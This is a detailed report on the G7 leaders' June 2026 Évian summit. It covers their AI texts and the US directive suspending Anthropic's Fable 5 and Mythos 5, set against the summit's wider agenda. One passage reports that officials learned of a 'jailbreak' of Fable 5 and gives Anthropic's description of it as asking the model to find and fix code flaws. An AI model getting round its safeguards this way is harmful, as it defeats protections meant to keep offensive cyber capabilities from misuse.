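# The G7 leaders' June 2026 Évian pledge on advanced AI

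## The G7 and the days before the Évian AI session

On 17 June 2026, the last day of their summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, the G7 leaders pledged to coordinate more closely on the risks and opportunities of advanced artificial intelligence. The pledge is a political commitment and is not legally binding. Its written basis is one paragraph in the Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth (the "growth statement"), in which the leaders asked finance ministers, central bank governors and cyber experts to talk further and share information. The leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American AI models, but it does not appear in that statement. Five days before the pledge, a US government order had led the American AI company Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models worldwide.

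### How the G7 writes its texts

The G7 is an informal group of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union attends every summit but is not one of the seven and never holds the presidency (Malay Mail, 2026). The group dates from 1975, when France proposed it in response to the first oil crisis. Russia joined in 1997, making the group the G8, but the other members suspended Russia in 2014 after it annexed Crimea.

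The G7's seven members still produce a large share of the world's economic output, about $55 trillion in 2025, or some 45%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The French Foreign Ministry says the group has no legal existence or permanent secretariat, and a different member takes the presidency and hosts the summit each year. The G7 cannot pass laws, has no treaty that a member could breach, and has no staff of its own to follow up on a promise after the presidency changes.

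Most of the writing happens before the leaders meet. Each leader's personal envoy, known as a sherpa, spends months negotiating drafts with the help of deputies called sous-sherpas. For Évian, the sherpas met from January to June. France also brought in five partner countries (Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea), which the French Foreign Ministry says contributed to the preparatory talks from the beginning of the year.

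Every member must accept the wording of a text before it goes out in the leaders' name. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, stressed that the leaders had adopted all their Évian statements unanimously. Any one government can remove a sentence by refusing it, so the final text tends to be limited to what the most reluctant member will accept. In 2026 that member was usually the United States. According to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026), France built the agenda to avoid subjects on which Washington would not engage or would take a position the others could not accept. Its examples include climate change, the future of the trading system and broad governance of digital technology. If that account is right, France had excluded general rules for AI before the sherpas had much to negotiate.

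G7 summits have traditionally ended with a single communiqué. The Évian summit produced nine separate statements instead, making 2026 the second year in a row without a communiqué (Xinhua, *No final communique issued at Evian G7 summit*, 2026). In 2025, Canada, as host, issued a "chair's summary" instead after President Trump left halfway through the summit (Euronews, 2026).

There are two accounts of why France chose this format. Diplomatic sources told the Japanese agency Kyodo, according to Xinhua, that the organisers gave up on a communiqué during the preparations to avoid highlighting differences between the United States and its allies. Chatham House points to the partner countries, which could choose which texts to endorse. All five endorsed the one on protecting minors online, while support for the others varied. Both accounts can be true, but the first probably explains more, since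 the G7 had already dropped the communiqué in Canada, before France deepened the partners' role. An analysis by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto is also closer to the first account, since it attributes the summit's focused statements to the other leaders' wish to adapt the institution to Trump's style of diplomacy.

The nine texts deal with geopolitical issues, cancer, an Ebola outbreak, international partnerships, critical mineral supply chains, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and a safer digital space for minors. None is about AI. There was no general communiqué, so anything the leaders wanted to write about AI had to go in a statement on another subject.

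### Frontier models and the order of 2 June

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The definition is relative, so a model drops out of the category as better ones appear, and it doesn't specify how capable a model must be to qualify. The leaders used the term "frontier artificial intelligence models" in the growth statement without defining it.

The US government had begun work on a sharper but non-public definition two weeks before the summit. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told several agencies to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models".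 The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define that term; the agencies had until 1 August to settle a definition. The order provides for sharing assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not provide for sharing them with allied governments.

The order also called for a voluntary framework, again within 60 days. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would select together. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls the arrangement a "preview before the preview". The 30 days are measured from the release to partners, although summaries often measure them from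 the public release, which may come later.

The order's "trusted partners" are also easy to confuse with those discussed at Évian. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of the partners in the order, whose stated aim is to strengthen the cybersecurity of such infrastructure. At Évian, people used the term for countries or companies that Washington might exempt from its limits on access.

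It is unclear what the government would do with its 30 days. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) observe in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order never directly mentions testing, and that the only evaluative purpose it gives for the early-access window is identifying covered models.

Trump's order expressly withholds authority for any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This gives developers and their foreign customers only limited assurance, because it applies only to the order's section on frontier models. A general clause preserves government departments' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

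### The June 12 directive

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes Fable 5 as essentially Mythos with safety guardrails for public use. The guardrails mattered because of Mythos's cybersecurity capabilities. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours to look for ways around them.

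Three days after the launch, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive did not bar American users, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

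The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting a model to bypass its safeguards. The company said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that it found only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic was an interested party, but the government had published no competing account by the time the leaders met, so the other six members had little basis for judging whether the danger justified the cut-off.

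The directive was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, under export control law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which draws on the text that Bloomberg published on 16 June, identifies it as an "is informed" letter, a confidential written notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a given kind of export. Four members of the House of Representatives described it the same way when they wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for its legal basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), written the day before the lunch, wrongly says that Trump had "signed an executive order" banning foreign access to the best American models. Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June, but it contains no such ban.

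An executive order is signed by the president and published in the Federal Register, whereas an "is informed" letter goes privately to one firm. According to S&P Global, Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler said such a letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The Commerce Department can also loosen a licence requirement with another letter. It began to do so in late June, when, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The other G7 governments had no warning and no published rule to consult, but one cabinet member could relax the restriction, so they could bargain over access.

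The directive's legality is disputed. Lutnick's department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) sees some factual basis for the finding of risk, given the models' reported offensive capabilities, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

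*Harvard Law Review* raises a more basic doubt, that it is hard to say what technology Anthropic has released. American law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's home country, but a customer who types a prompt and reads the reply never sees the model's code or its weights (the trained model's numerical parameters). The government would probably answer that users can copy a model's abilities by training another system on large numbers of its replies. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more willing to accept that the authority is plausible. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, too late to affect the summit.

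Allied leaders reacted at once. On the way to Évian, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that the EU avoided a public quarrel and pressed for closer cooperation with Washington.

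### The working lunch of 17 June

France had arranged the AI session, held over lunch, before the suspension. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026) reported the French guest list on the morning of 12 June, more than thirteen hours before the directive reached Anthropic. The suspension then gave the guests much more to discuss.

The official timetable, in the G7 Research Group's *Program for the 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026), lists a working lunch at 12:30 on the final day, titled "Ensuring a safe, fast and efficient deployment of artificial intelligence". Macron said that the leaders of the G7 and partner countries took part, with "around a dozen" heads of technology companies. Politico counted 11. The table combines a non-exhaustive list that Macron's office gave Reuters journalist Michel Rose with an Italian firm named by ABC News. Both reports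 predate the lunch, so they list expected attendees.

| Country | Company (head or representative) |
|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis; based in London, owned by Google), Meta (Alex Wang), Salesforce (Marc Benioff) |
| Canada | Cohere (Aidan Gomez) |
| France | Mistral AI (Arthur Mensch) |
| Germany | Black Forest Labs (Robin Rombach) |
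| Italy | Domyn |
| Japan | Sakana AI (Ren Ito) |
| United Kingdom | Synthesia (Victor Riparbelli) |
| India | Sarvam AI (Pratyush Kumar) |

Every G7 country had a company on the list, and India was the only partner country with one. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, sees this as a deliberate choice and a sign that the six members other than the United States did not want to depend on American suppliers. That seems a fair reading, although a host who invited one firm per member out of courtesy would have produced much the same list. The companies were far from equals, since the models whose withdrawal had caused the alarm came from one of the American firms.

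The lunch lasted more than two hours. Trump sat next to Altman and opposite Amodei, and said afterwards that his administration's talks with Anthropic were "going fine". Mensch told Politico that the suspension "wasn't addressed head-on" and that the guests had approached it by discussing how supply chains depend on each other. The executives also suggested ideas for common standards.

Tanner and colleagues call the invitation to AI executives unprecedented, which is true of AI companies but not of company heads in general. Kirton, who is more reliable on summit history than on the directive, identifies one earlier formal session between leaders and business figures during a summit. At the 2011 G8 summit in Deauville, also hosted by France, President Nicolas Sarkozy held a meeting with internet executives.

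The leaders had held their session on economic growth at nine that morning, and the sherpas had been working on the summit's texts for months. An idea first raised over lunch therefore had little chance of getting into the growth statement before Macron presented the results at three o'clock.

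## What the leaders' texts say about AI, and what they commit governments to

The leaders' Évian text on frontier models is three sentences long (106 words). It appears in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*, which has about 1,300 words and deals mainly with energy, trade and imbalances between economies. The same paragraph ends with a sentence on quantum technologies and the financial system, and the paragraph before it covers the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the development banks. This placement suggests that the drafters saw frontier AI mainly as a financial-system issue.

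### The three sentences on frontier models

The G7 leaders cite "the rapid advancement of capabilities" of frontier models and "ask" their finance ministers and central bank governors "to further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks arising from artificial intelligence". Frontier models are the reason for the request, but the discussion is to cover AI of any kind, "including in the financial sector". The leaders also ask them to consider what AI means for productivity and labour markets. The word "further" implies that such talks were already under way, so the ministers and governors could meet the request by continuing those talks.

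The leaders want them to do this "in coordination with" financial supervisors and representatives of "global financial institutions and tech companies". Elsewhere in the statement, the leaders use "international financial institutions" for public lenders such as the IMF, so the "global" ones are probably large private banks and insurers. The leaders name no technology company and set no conditions for taking part, so an AI developer could help shape the official discussion of risks from its own products. They do not include trade unions, although labour markets are on the agenda.

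The leaders then "ask" the G7 Cyber Expert Group to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices". This is a standing group of finance ministries, central banks and supervisors that works on cyber risk in the financial system. The request applies only "as appropriate", so the group can decide how much to do. The leaders don't specify what information its members should share, or with whom. It could be general warnings to banks, or details of a model's hacking abilities that only the developer and the US government hold.

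The leaders give "recent developments regarding frontier artificial intelligence models" as their reason. This could refer to both the models' growing ability to find software flaws and the June 12 directive. The statement does not mention the directive, Anthropic or access to models.

Finally, the leaders encourage "further dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and relevant institutions in existing G7 groups". "Encourage" is weaker than "ask", and they don't identify the agencies, institutions or groups. The word "existing" suggests they did not want to create a new group.

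The phrase "further discuss" is better evidence of how little the leaders required than the verb "ask", since a minister can discuss a subject indefinitely without reaching a conclusion. In several other Évian texts the leaders "task" their ministers, which sounds more like an order. But the Cyber Expert Group includes the G7's central banks, which are independent, so heads of government cannot instruct them. The leaders also used "ask" when they gave their digital ministers an assignment on child safety with a date attached.

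The choice of officials matters more for the dispute over access. The leaders made no request of the ministries that control exports, such as the US Commerce Department, which had issued the June 12 directive. Nor did they ask anything of their digital ministers or the public institutes that test AI models. A European finance minister could still complain to the US Treasury secretary about losing access to a model, but the Treasury had not issued the directive.

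Three partner countries, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea, support the growth statement. Brazil and India do not, even though an Indian company was on the guest list for the AI lunch. Their lack of support is weak evidence of disagreement about AI, because a partner had to support the whole statement or none of it, and the long passages on trade and external surpluses may have been the obstacle. Supporting the statement also commits the three countries to nothing on AI, because the leaders address "our" ministers and governors, meaning those of the G7.

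### What the leaders left out

The AI paragraph sets no deadline, commits no money and creates no new body. The leaders did not ask anyone to report back to them. They set no limits on models, on the companies that build them, or on a government's power to withdraw a model from foreign customers. They promised no action of their own, since all three sentences direct other people to act. In the next sentence, however, they say they "intend to continue" their own efforts on quantum technologies.

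The same leaders were much more exact on other subjects during the same three days, though summit texts are often vague. In their declaration on critical minerals, the G7 (2026) leaders aimed to reduce their dependence on any single outside supplier of rare earths and permanent magnets to under 60% by 2030. They told ministers to set a target for other minerals before the end of the year, and they founded an alliance and a platform to coordinate the work. In the G7's *Leaders' Declaration on the Fight Against Drug Trafficking* (2026), they gave ministers until November to get a network of ports running and write an action plan against criminal infiltration of institutions. The G7's *Leaders' call for a coordinated response to the Bundibugyo ebola outbreak* (2026) lists sums of money, including up to $500 million in additional American spending on the response.

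In the growth statement, the G7 leaders called on the IMF and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to "monitor and report" on how policies in the major economies contribute to economic imbalances. They gave no organisation a similar job for AI.

Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, attributes the lack of general AI commitments partly to Washington, which was still working out its own position on common G7 regulation. This seems plausible given that week's events, though Kirton offers no account from inside the negotiations. Lack of time is another possible explanation, since the sherpas had less than five days to respond to the directive. That would explain why the leaders ignored the loss of access, but not why they set no date for the finance ministers' discussion, which they could have done at any point since January.

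A few phrases elsewhere could be read as AI policy. In the growth statement, the leaders call on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions" in a passage about energy and other commodities, though the phrase could also describe the June 12 directive. They also plan to keep discussing weaknesses in strategic sectors, "including critical technologies", and "the risk of technology leakage". In the minerals declaration, they commit to coordinate on "policy measures for technology control". A government could raise AI chips or models under these headings, but the others are not obliged to agree, and the surrounding sentences are about non-market trade practices and the competitiveness of industries that process minerals.

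### What the press reported

Reuters reported that the leaders had "pledged closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI", in a story published by techpartner.news as *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). It also reported that they would "task" regulators, cybersecurity experts and finance officials with "assessing" the effects that frontier models could have on jobs, productivity and financial stability. A later version of the story, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026), also uses the words "task" and "assessing".

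"Closer coordination" is the agency's summary, but the AI paragraph uses "coordination" only to describe how the finance ministers and governors should work with supervisors and companies. The summary is fair, though generous, because sharing more information is a way of coordinating.

Reuters's word "assessing" is harder to defend, because an assessment ends in a finding that others can read and dispute, and the leaders asked for a discussion. Reuters also combined separate requests. The leaders did not ask the cyber experts to look at jobs or productivity, and they mentioned regulators only as people the ministers should coordinate with. Reuters wrote "financial stability" for the leaders' "in the financial sector", which is broader and less alarming. Such compression is normal for a news agency writing within hours, but someone who read only the Reuters report would expect an official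 study of AI's economic effects, which the leaders did not request.

The leaders published nothing on access to advanced AI systems or common principles for sharing their benefits. DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) refers to these subjects when it reports that the leaders "did not agree on a joint declaration". This is consistent with Reuters's report, which refers to the growth statement. The "trusted partners" scheme is also part of the discussions on access and shared benefits, and Reuters correctly described it as something the leaders had only discussed.

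Politico went further than either. Its report opens by saying that the leaders and AI executives agreed in their talks that the West should come together to "rein in" the most capable models and so keep China at bay. None of the nine statements contains an agreement to limit what AI models can do, which is what Politico's wording describes if read literally.

Politico relied on interviews and readouts from five people who were in the room, so there is no reason to doubt that participants spoke this way. But the details later in its report are milder than the opening. The takeaway from the lunch was "the idea of defining standards" for developers of frontier models, and a standard for testing a model need not restrict its abilities. Macron said he worried that authoritarian regimes might get hold of frontier models, which is a reason to control who has them. The executives had no power to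 commit any government.

Macron made a similar claim on the record at his closing press conference. He described a platform on which several democracies would establish common AI standards, said that this was "exactly what we have agreed upon", and announced a ministerial meeting in September to finalise it. The platform does not appear in any of the nine unanimous statements he had listed earlier in the press conference. Until ministers wrote something down, the agreement consisted of Macron's description and the other leaders' understanding of what they had accepted over lunch.

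### AI in the other eight statements

The words "artificial intelligence" appear in only two of the other eight statements, those on cancer and on the safety of minors. Some of the rest cover related subjects. The G7's *Leaders' Declaration on Mutually Beneficial International Partnerships* (2026) includes a promise to promote resilient digital infrastructure. The G7's *Leaders' declaration on tackling migrant smuggling* refers back to the leaders' plan to work with online platforms on removing content that smugglers use.

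The most surprising gap is in the G7 (2026) leaders' statement on geopolitical issues. It mentions North Korea's cybercrimes and cryptocurrency thefts, but it does not present frontier models as a security matter between democracies and authoritarian states, as both Macron and Politico's sources did. This statement was the natural place for the seven governments to take that position jointly, if they had been ready to.

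In the cancer call, the G7 leaders mention AI three times, always as a useful tool and never with particular reference to frontier models. They want to use it, "where appropriate", to analyse clinical, genomic and imaging data on young patients without transferring the data directly between countries. They hope it will help bring research results into clinical practice faster. They also want to promote its "secure, responsible and trustworthy use" in early detection, clinical decisions and palliative care. The leaders present all of these as things "we intend to work towards". They promise to review progress on the cancer text as a whole, but set no date. This is still more follow-up than they promised on frontier models.

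### The call on minors

The G7 leaders discuss AI at greatest length in their Leaders' Call on a Safer Digital Space for Minors (the "minors call"), which is about the online lives of people under 18. All five partner countries support it. According to Kirton, Macron had put the subject on the agenda months earlier, so the Anthropic affair did not prompt it.

The G7 leaders recognise that chatbots, which they call "conversational artificial intelligence tools", offer opportunities for education but also pose risks to young users' well-being and safety. They consider it "important" for providers to apply safety settings by default, including parental controls and age checks, "in a timely manner". This is an opinion about what companies should do, so a provider that ignores it breaks no rule unless a country's law already requires those settings.

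Age assurance covers methods of establishing how old a user is, from checking an identity document to estimating age from a photograph. The leaders call on companies to use "effective and innovative" age-assurance mechanisms that preserve privacy, but qualify this with "respective jurisdictions, national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Countries can therefore claim to be following the call whether they impose strict age checks or none.

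The leaders are most cautious on synthetic content, meaning machine-generated images, sound or text. They support the industry's "ongoing efforts" to improve technical methods for showing where content comes from, and would like these methods to work across services "when feasible", but they do not ask for mandatory labels. They add that approaches to transparency "continue to be explored", which seems to be a polite way of recording disagreement. Macron evidently wanted more, since he told reporters that several leaders had stressed marking AI content and that he would push for action at European level.

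In the nine statements, the G7 leaders come closest to setting a limit on AI when they address sexual abuse material. They are "strongly committed to prohibiting" its generation, manipulation and distribution, and they extend this commitment to criminal activity involving intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes. They say companies "must" detect and remove such material from their platforms, and they call the prohibition "a non-negotiable principle in the development and deployment of artificial intelligence systems".

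The prohibition is only partly new. The G7's digital ministers noted in May that creating, possessing and distributing child sexual abuse material is already illegal across the group, and the leaders again defer to national legal frameworks. The word "development" may be the most useful part because it extends the principle to companies that train models, whereas much of the call concerns the platforms where people meet and share content.

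Near the end of the call, the leaders say that science and policy benefit from "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models and algorithmic systems "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". At least one commentator, Bitter, has misread this sentence, quoting it without its ending and presenting it as something the leaders "unanimously agreed to" as part of their cooperation on AI in general.

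The missing words change the meaning considerably. The leaders did not accept common methods for evaluating frontier models, which Sam Altman of OpenAI had argued for over lunch. On Bitter's reading, they had done so in writing that same day, Trump included. Even on child safety, they only observe that research "benefits from" such methods and promise to work with others in support of that research. A government could still cite the sentence later as a precedent, and a method for testing whether a chatbot endangers children might help test for other risks, but extending the text to those risks would need a new agreement.

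In their call on minors, the leaders also set their only deadline for any request bearing on AI. They ask their ministers to meet regularly and to assess "the progress of this work" by the end of 2026. The work is a Common Set of Principles that the G7 (2026) digital and technology ministers adopted in Paris on 29 May. Four of the seven principles concern age assurance, protective default settings, parental controls and education. The others cover sexual abuse material, companies' assessments of their own risks, and cooperation between companies and outsiders such as researchers and parents. The ministers treat chatbots and other generative AI as a new source of mostly familiar dangers.

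The ministers went further on one point than the leaders did three weeks later. They wrote that recommendation systems should not maximise minors' attention and engagement. The leaders said only that features that maximise attention have "raised concerns".

The review will be hard to fail. The G7 ministers accept that jurisdictions may take "their own unique approaches" to implementing the principles, so there is no common measure of progress. Neither the ministers nor the leaders set any indicators. The ministers will be assessing their own project, and the leaders did not require them to publish the result.

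The digital ministers had AI security and the protection of minors on the agenda when they met online on 20 October. The chair's statement afterwards covered only AI security, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). The ministers therefore have until the end of December to assess the work on minors, if they mean to publish an assessment.

In *Test for G7 leaders will be holding tech firms accountable*, the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group, welcomed the minors call but said that its test would be "implementation and enforcement". The group objected to the reliance on parental controls, digital literacy and removing content after the event, which it saw as a sign of the industry's influence. It also overstated the minors call, saying that the leaders had called for technology companies to be accountable for assessing and reducing risks to children.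 The word "accountability" occurs only once in the call, in a sentence about what evidence-based policy needs.

### What a political commitment can do

All nine statements are political commitments, which no court can enforce. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is a written agreement between states that international law governs. Lawyers judge whether a text qualifies by what the governments intended, so a title such as "declaration" or "communiqué" does not settle the question. In 1978 the International Court of Justice considered Greece's claim that a joint communiqué by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers gave the court jurisdiction over a dispute in the Aegean Sea. The judges accepted that a communiqué could be a binding agreement, but they found from the wording and circumstances of this one that the two leaders had not committed themselves to bringing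 the case to court.

The Évian paragraph on AI would easily fail that test, because "ask" and "encourage" create no duty between governments and the leaders were speaking to their own officials. In the minerals declaration, the G7 leaders called their new alliance "non-binding", presumably because its written terms and outside members might otherwise have made it look like a treaty.

The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced his resignation on 22 June, five days after the summit. A treaty would have bound the United Kingdom under his successor, but the new government can drop the Évian requests without telling anyone if it no longer finds them useful.

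Kirton calls G7 commitments "politically binding", meaning that a government that breaks one must answer to the other members and its own public, even though it has broken no law. This pressure works best when the promise is precise. If the ports network does not exist by the end of November, ministers will clearly have missed their deadline. It would be hard to show that finance ministers had failed to "further discuss" AI. Kirton concludes that the leaders made no commitments on AI at Évian apart from those on minors' safety. That reading is strict, since the leaders did name the officials who should act, but it is right about how little anyone could later hold against them.

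The paragraph can still give finance ministry officials a reason to put frontier models on an agenda and ask colleagues for information. Because every leader accepted the wording, an official from a smaller member can also quote it to an American counterpart who would rather not discuss the subject.

Political texts have occasionally led to much more than this. At their 1989 summit in Paris, the G7 leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force, which issues recommendations against money laundering. These are not a treaty, but most countries have written them into national law, partly because the task force reviews its members and publicly lists countries with serious failings. The Évian leaders provided no comparable standing body, written standards or inspection system for AI.

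The table lists the AI clauses in the nine statements. None of the clauses creates a legal obligation, so the last column also shows how firmly the leaders worded each one.

| Statement | Addressee | Action | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Finance ministers and central bank governors | Further discuss opportunities and risks of AI, considering productivity and labour markets | None | None; a request |
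| Growth | G7 Cyber Expert Group | Enhance information sharing and identify best practices, "as appropriate" | None | None; a request that leaves the extent to the group |
| Growth | Cybersecurity agencies and "relevant institutions" | Hold further dialogue in existing G7 groups | None | None; encouragement |
| Minors | Digital service providers | Provide safe, age-appropriate services, including through age assurance | None | None; an appeal, subject to national law |
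| Minors | Chatbot providers | Apply default safety settings, parental controls and age assurance | None ("in a timely manner") | None; a statement of what is "important" |
| Minors | Industry | Improve technical means of identifying synthetic content | None | None; support for existing efforts |
| Minors | G7 governments | Prohibit child sexual abuse material and criminal activity involving non-consensual intimate images, including in AI development | None | None from the call itself; a firm political commitment alongside existing criminal law |
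| Minors | Digital service providers | Detect and remove such material | None | None from the call itself, despite the word "must" |
| Minors | G7 governments, with others | Support research and evaluations of AI's impact on minors' safety | None | None; a political commitment |
| Minors | Digital and technology ministers | Meet regularly and assess progress on the May principles | End of 2026 | None; a request |
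| Cancer | G7 governments | Use AI in data analysis, research and care | None; leaders will review progress | None; a statement of intent |

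## The work given to finance ministers, central banks and cyber experts

Finance officials were already working on frontier AI when the leaders met in Évian, which is probably the main reason the leaders gave them this work. After meeting in Paris, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors wrote in a communiqué dated 19 May 2026 that the Cyber Expert Group was mapping AI's cybersecurity risks and opportunities and working, "where appropriate", to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices" (G7, 2026). Four weeks later, the leaders used nearly the same words to ask the group to do the same thing.

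Two ambiguous phrases in the growth statement had already appeared in May. The ministers cited "recent developments regarding frontier AI models", and in a second communiqué of the same date, the G7 (2026) finance ministers and governors called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions". Both phrases predate the June 12 directive by more than three weeks, so neither began as a response to it. The leaders may have had the directive in mind when they kept the words, but nothing in the statement shows this.

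The finance ministers' interest in AI goes back further and began with economics. Digital Policy Alert's *G7* records that on 25 October 2024 they adopted a statement about a panel of experts on what AI means for economic and financial policy. By May 2026 their agenda also included cyberattacks. Jiji Press' *G7 Finance Chiefs Kick Off 2-Day Meeting in Paris* (2026) lists possible attacks that use the latest AI models against financial systems among the meeting's main subjects.

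Finance officials also have unusual power over the likely victims. A bank needs a licence, and its supervisor can require it to change how it runs its computers. Outside the European Union, few G7 officials have comparable standing powers over AI developers. The US government probably also found the subject easy to accept, since the US Treasury helps to lead the Cyber Expert Group and nobody was proposing general rules for AI.

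### How one flaw can reach many banks

All large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider read data or take control of a system. Someone who finds such a flaw can use it to break in or report it to the program's maker, who then writes a correction (a "patch"). Finding serious flaws used to take scarce experts a lot of time. A model that can read large amounts of code makes the search faster and easier for everyone, so a bank's safety depends more on whether it installs the patch before an attacker gets in.

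Banks are exposed to many of the same risks because they buy from the same suppliers. They rent computing from a few cloud companies, and much of their software contains the same free, open-source components. The Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms' conduct, stressed these dependencies in a joint statement on frontier AI. They pointed to outside providers, open-source software and supply chains as growing sources of risk, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*.

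A made-up example shows why it matters whether banks share software. Suppose ten banks each run their own payment software, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious break-in each year. The chance that at least one bank is broken into is about 9.6%, but the chance that all ten are is practically zero. Now suppose all ten use the same software, and there is a 1% chance each year that attackers use a flaw in it to break into every bank. The average number of banks broken into each year is still 0.1, and the chance of any break-in falls to 1%, but a break-in would now cause losses at all ten banks on the same day.

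If better tools for finding flaws raise each bank's annual chance of a break-in from 1% to 5%, the chance that five or more banks with separate software suffer one in the same year is only about one in 16,000. With shared software, a failure of all ten goes from once a century to once every twenty years. Real banks lie between these two cases, since they share only some systems, and an intruder who gets through one flaw may still meet other defences.

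A central bank can usually cope with one bank going offline for a day. Several outages at once are much harder to handle, because banks pay each other with money they expect to receive the same day. If Bank A cannot send a payment, Bank B may be unable to pay Bank C, even though nobody has attacked B or C. Customers who can't reach their accounts may also doubt that their money is safe, which can turn a technical failure into a run on deposits.

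The same capability also helps defenders. A bank can use a model to find and repair flaws in its own code, which is one reason allied governments wanted access to the strongest American models. Repair may then become the slow step, because a bank has to test a patch before installing it on a payment system, and a bad patch can itself cause an outage. The British authorities encouraged firms to use automated and AI-based defences that can respond about as fast as the attacks. Defensive work can also take many people. According to a headline on the Swedish business site Realtid, which also reported on the G7's plans (Colliander 2026, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*), Bank of America had brought in 1,000 consultants to plug "AI holes".

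After the Paris meeting, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told reporters that the G7 had agreed to strengthen information exchange "in light of recent developments in frontier AI models such as Mythos", according to the transcript in Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026). Anthropic launched Mythos 5 three weeks later, so she must have meant an earlier version.

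The finance ministers' and leaders' texts give no figures for how many flaws Mythos found, how serious they were or how often it could exploit them. According to Digital Watch's *UK authorities issue guidance on frontier AI cyber risks in finance*, the British authorities also wrote in general terms, saying that current frontier models can perform certain cyber tasks at high speed and scale. These documents therefore don't show how much more dangerous Mythos is than earlier models. The argument from shared suppliers doesn't depend on that comparison, because it applies to whichever model is best at finding flaws.

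### Finance ministers and central bank governors

The G7 finance ministers published at least three communiqués in the months before Évian. The first, dated 9 March (G7, 2026), followed an online meeting about the conflict in the Middle East and its effects on energy and financial markets. The other two, both dated 19 May, came from the Paris meeting. The ministers and central bank governors issued one of these after consulting Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea. It covers the world economy and trade imbalances and does not mention AI. The other, which the G7 members negotiated among themselves, contains all the material on frontier models.

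In that text the ministers welcomed an "ongoing discussion" about AI in the financial sector among experts from central banks, finance ministries, supervisors and "global financial institutions". They also said their staff were monitoring how AI was spreading through companies and how businesses expected it to change productivity and employment. A G7 central bank working group on digitalisation was surveying businesses on the subject. The ministers said the results might go into a "G7 AI dashboard", which they planned to update and publish in November.

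So the leaders' request added less than it seems to. Supervisors and large financial institutions were already in the talks, and productivity and jobs were already under study. The leaders made three changes:

- They asked the ministers and governors themselves to discuss AI, where the May text had described a discussion among experts.
- They extended the subject from AI in finance to AI generally.
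- They brought in technology companies.

The last change is probably the most useful. A bank knows which of its systems would cause the most damage if they failed, but usually only the developer knows early on what a new model can do to them. If the two never talk, supervisors have to guess which repairs are urgent. But a developer has reasons to describe its model favorably, and the leaders gave the ministers no way to check what companies tell them.

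The ministers had named a working group, a product and a month, while the leaders mentioned neither the survey nor the dashboard.

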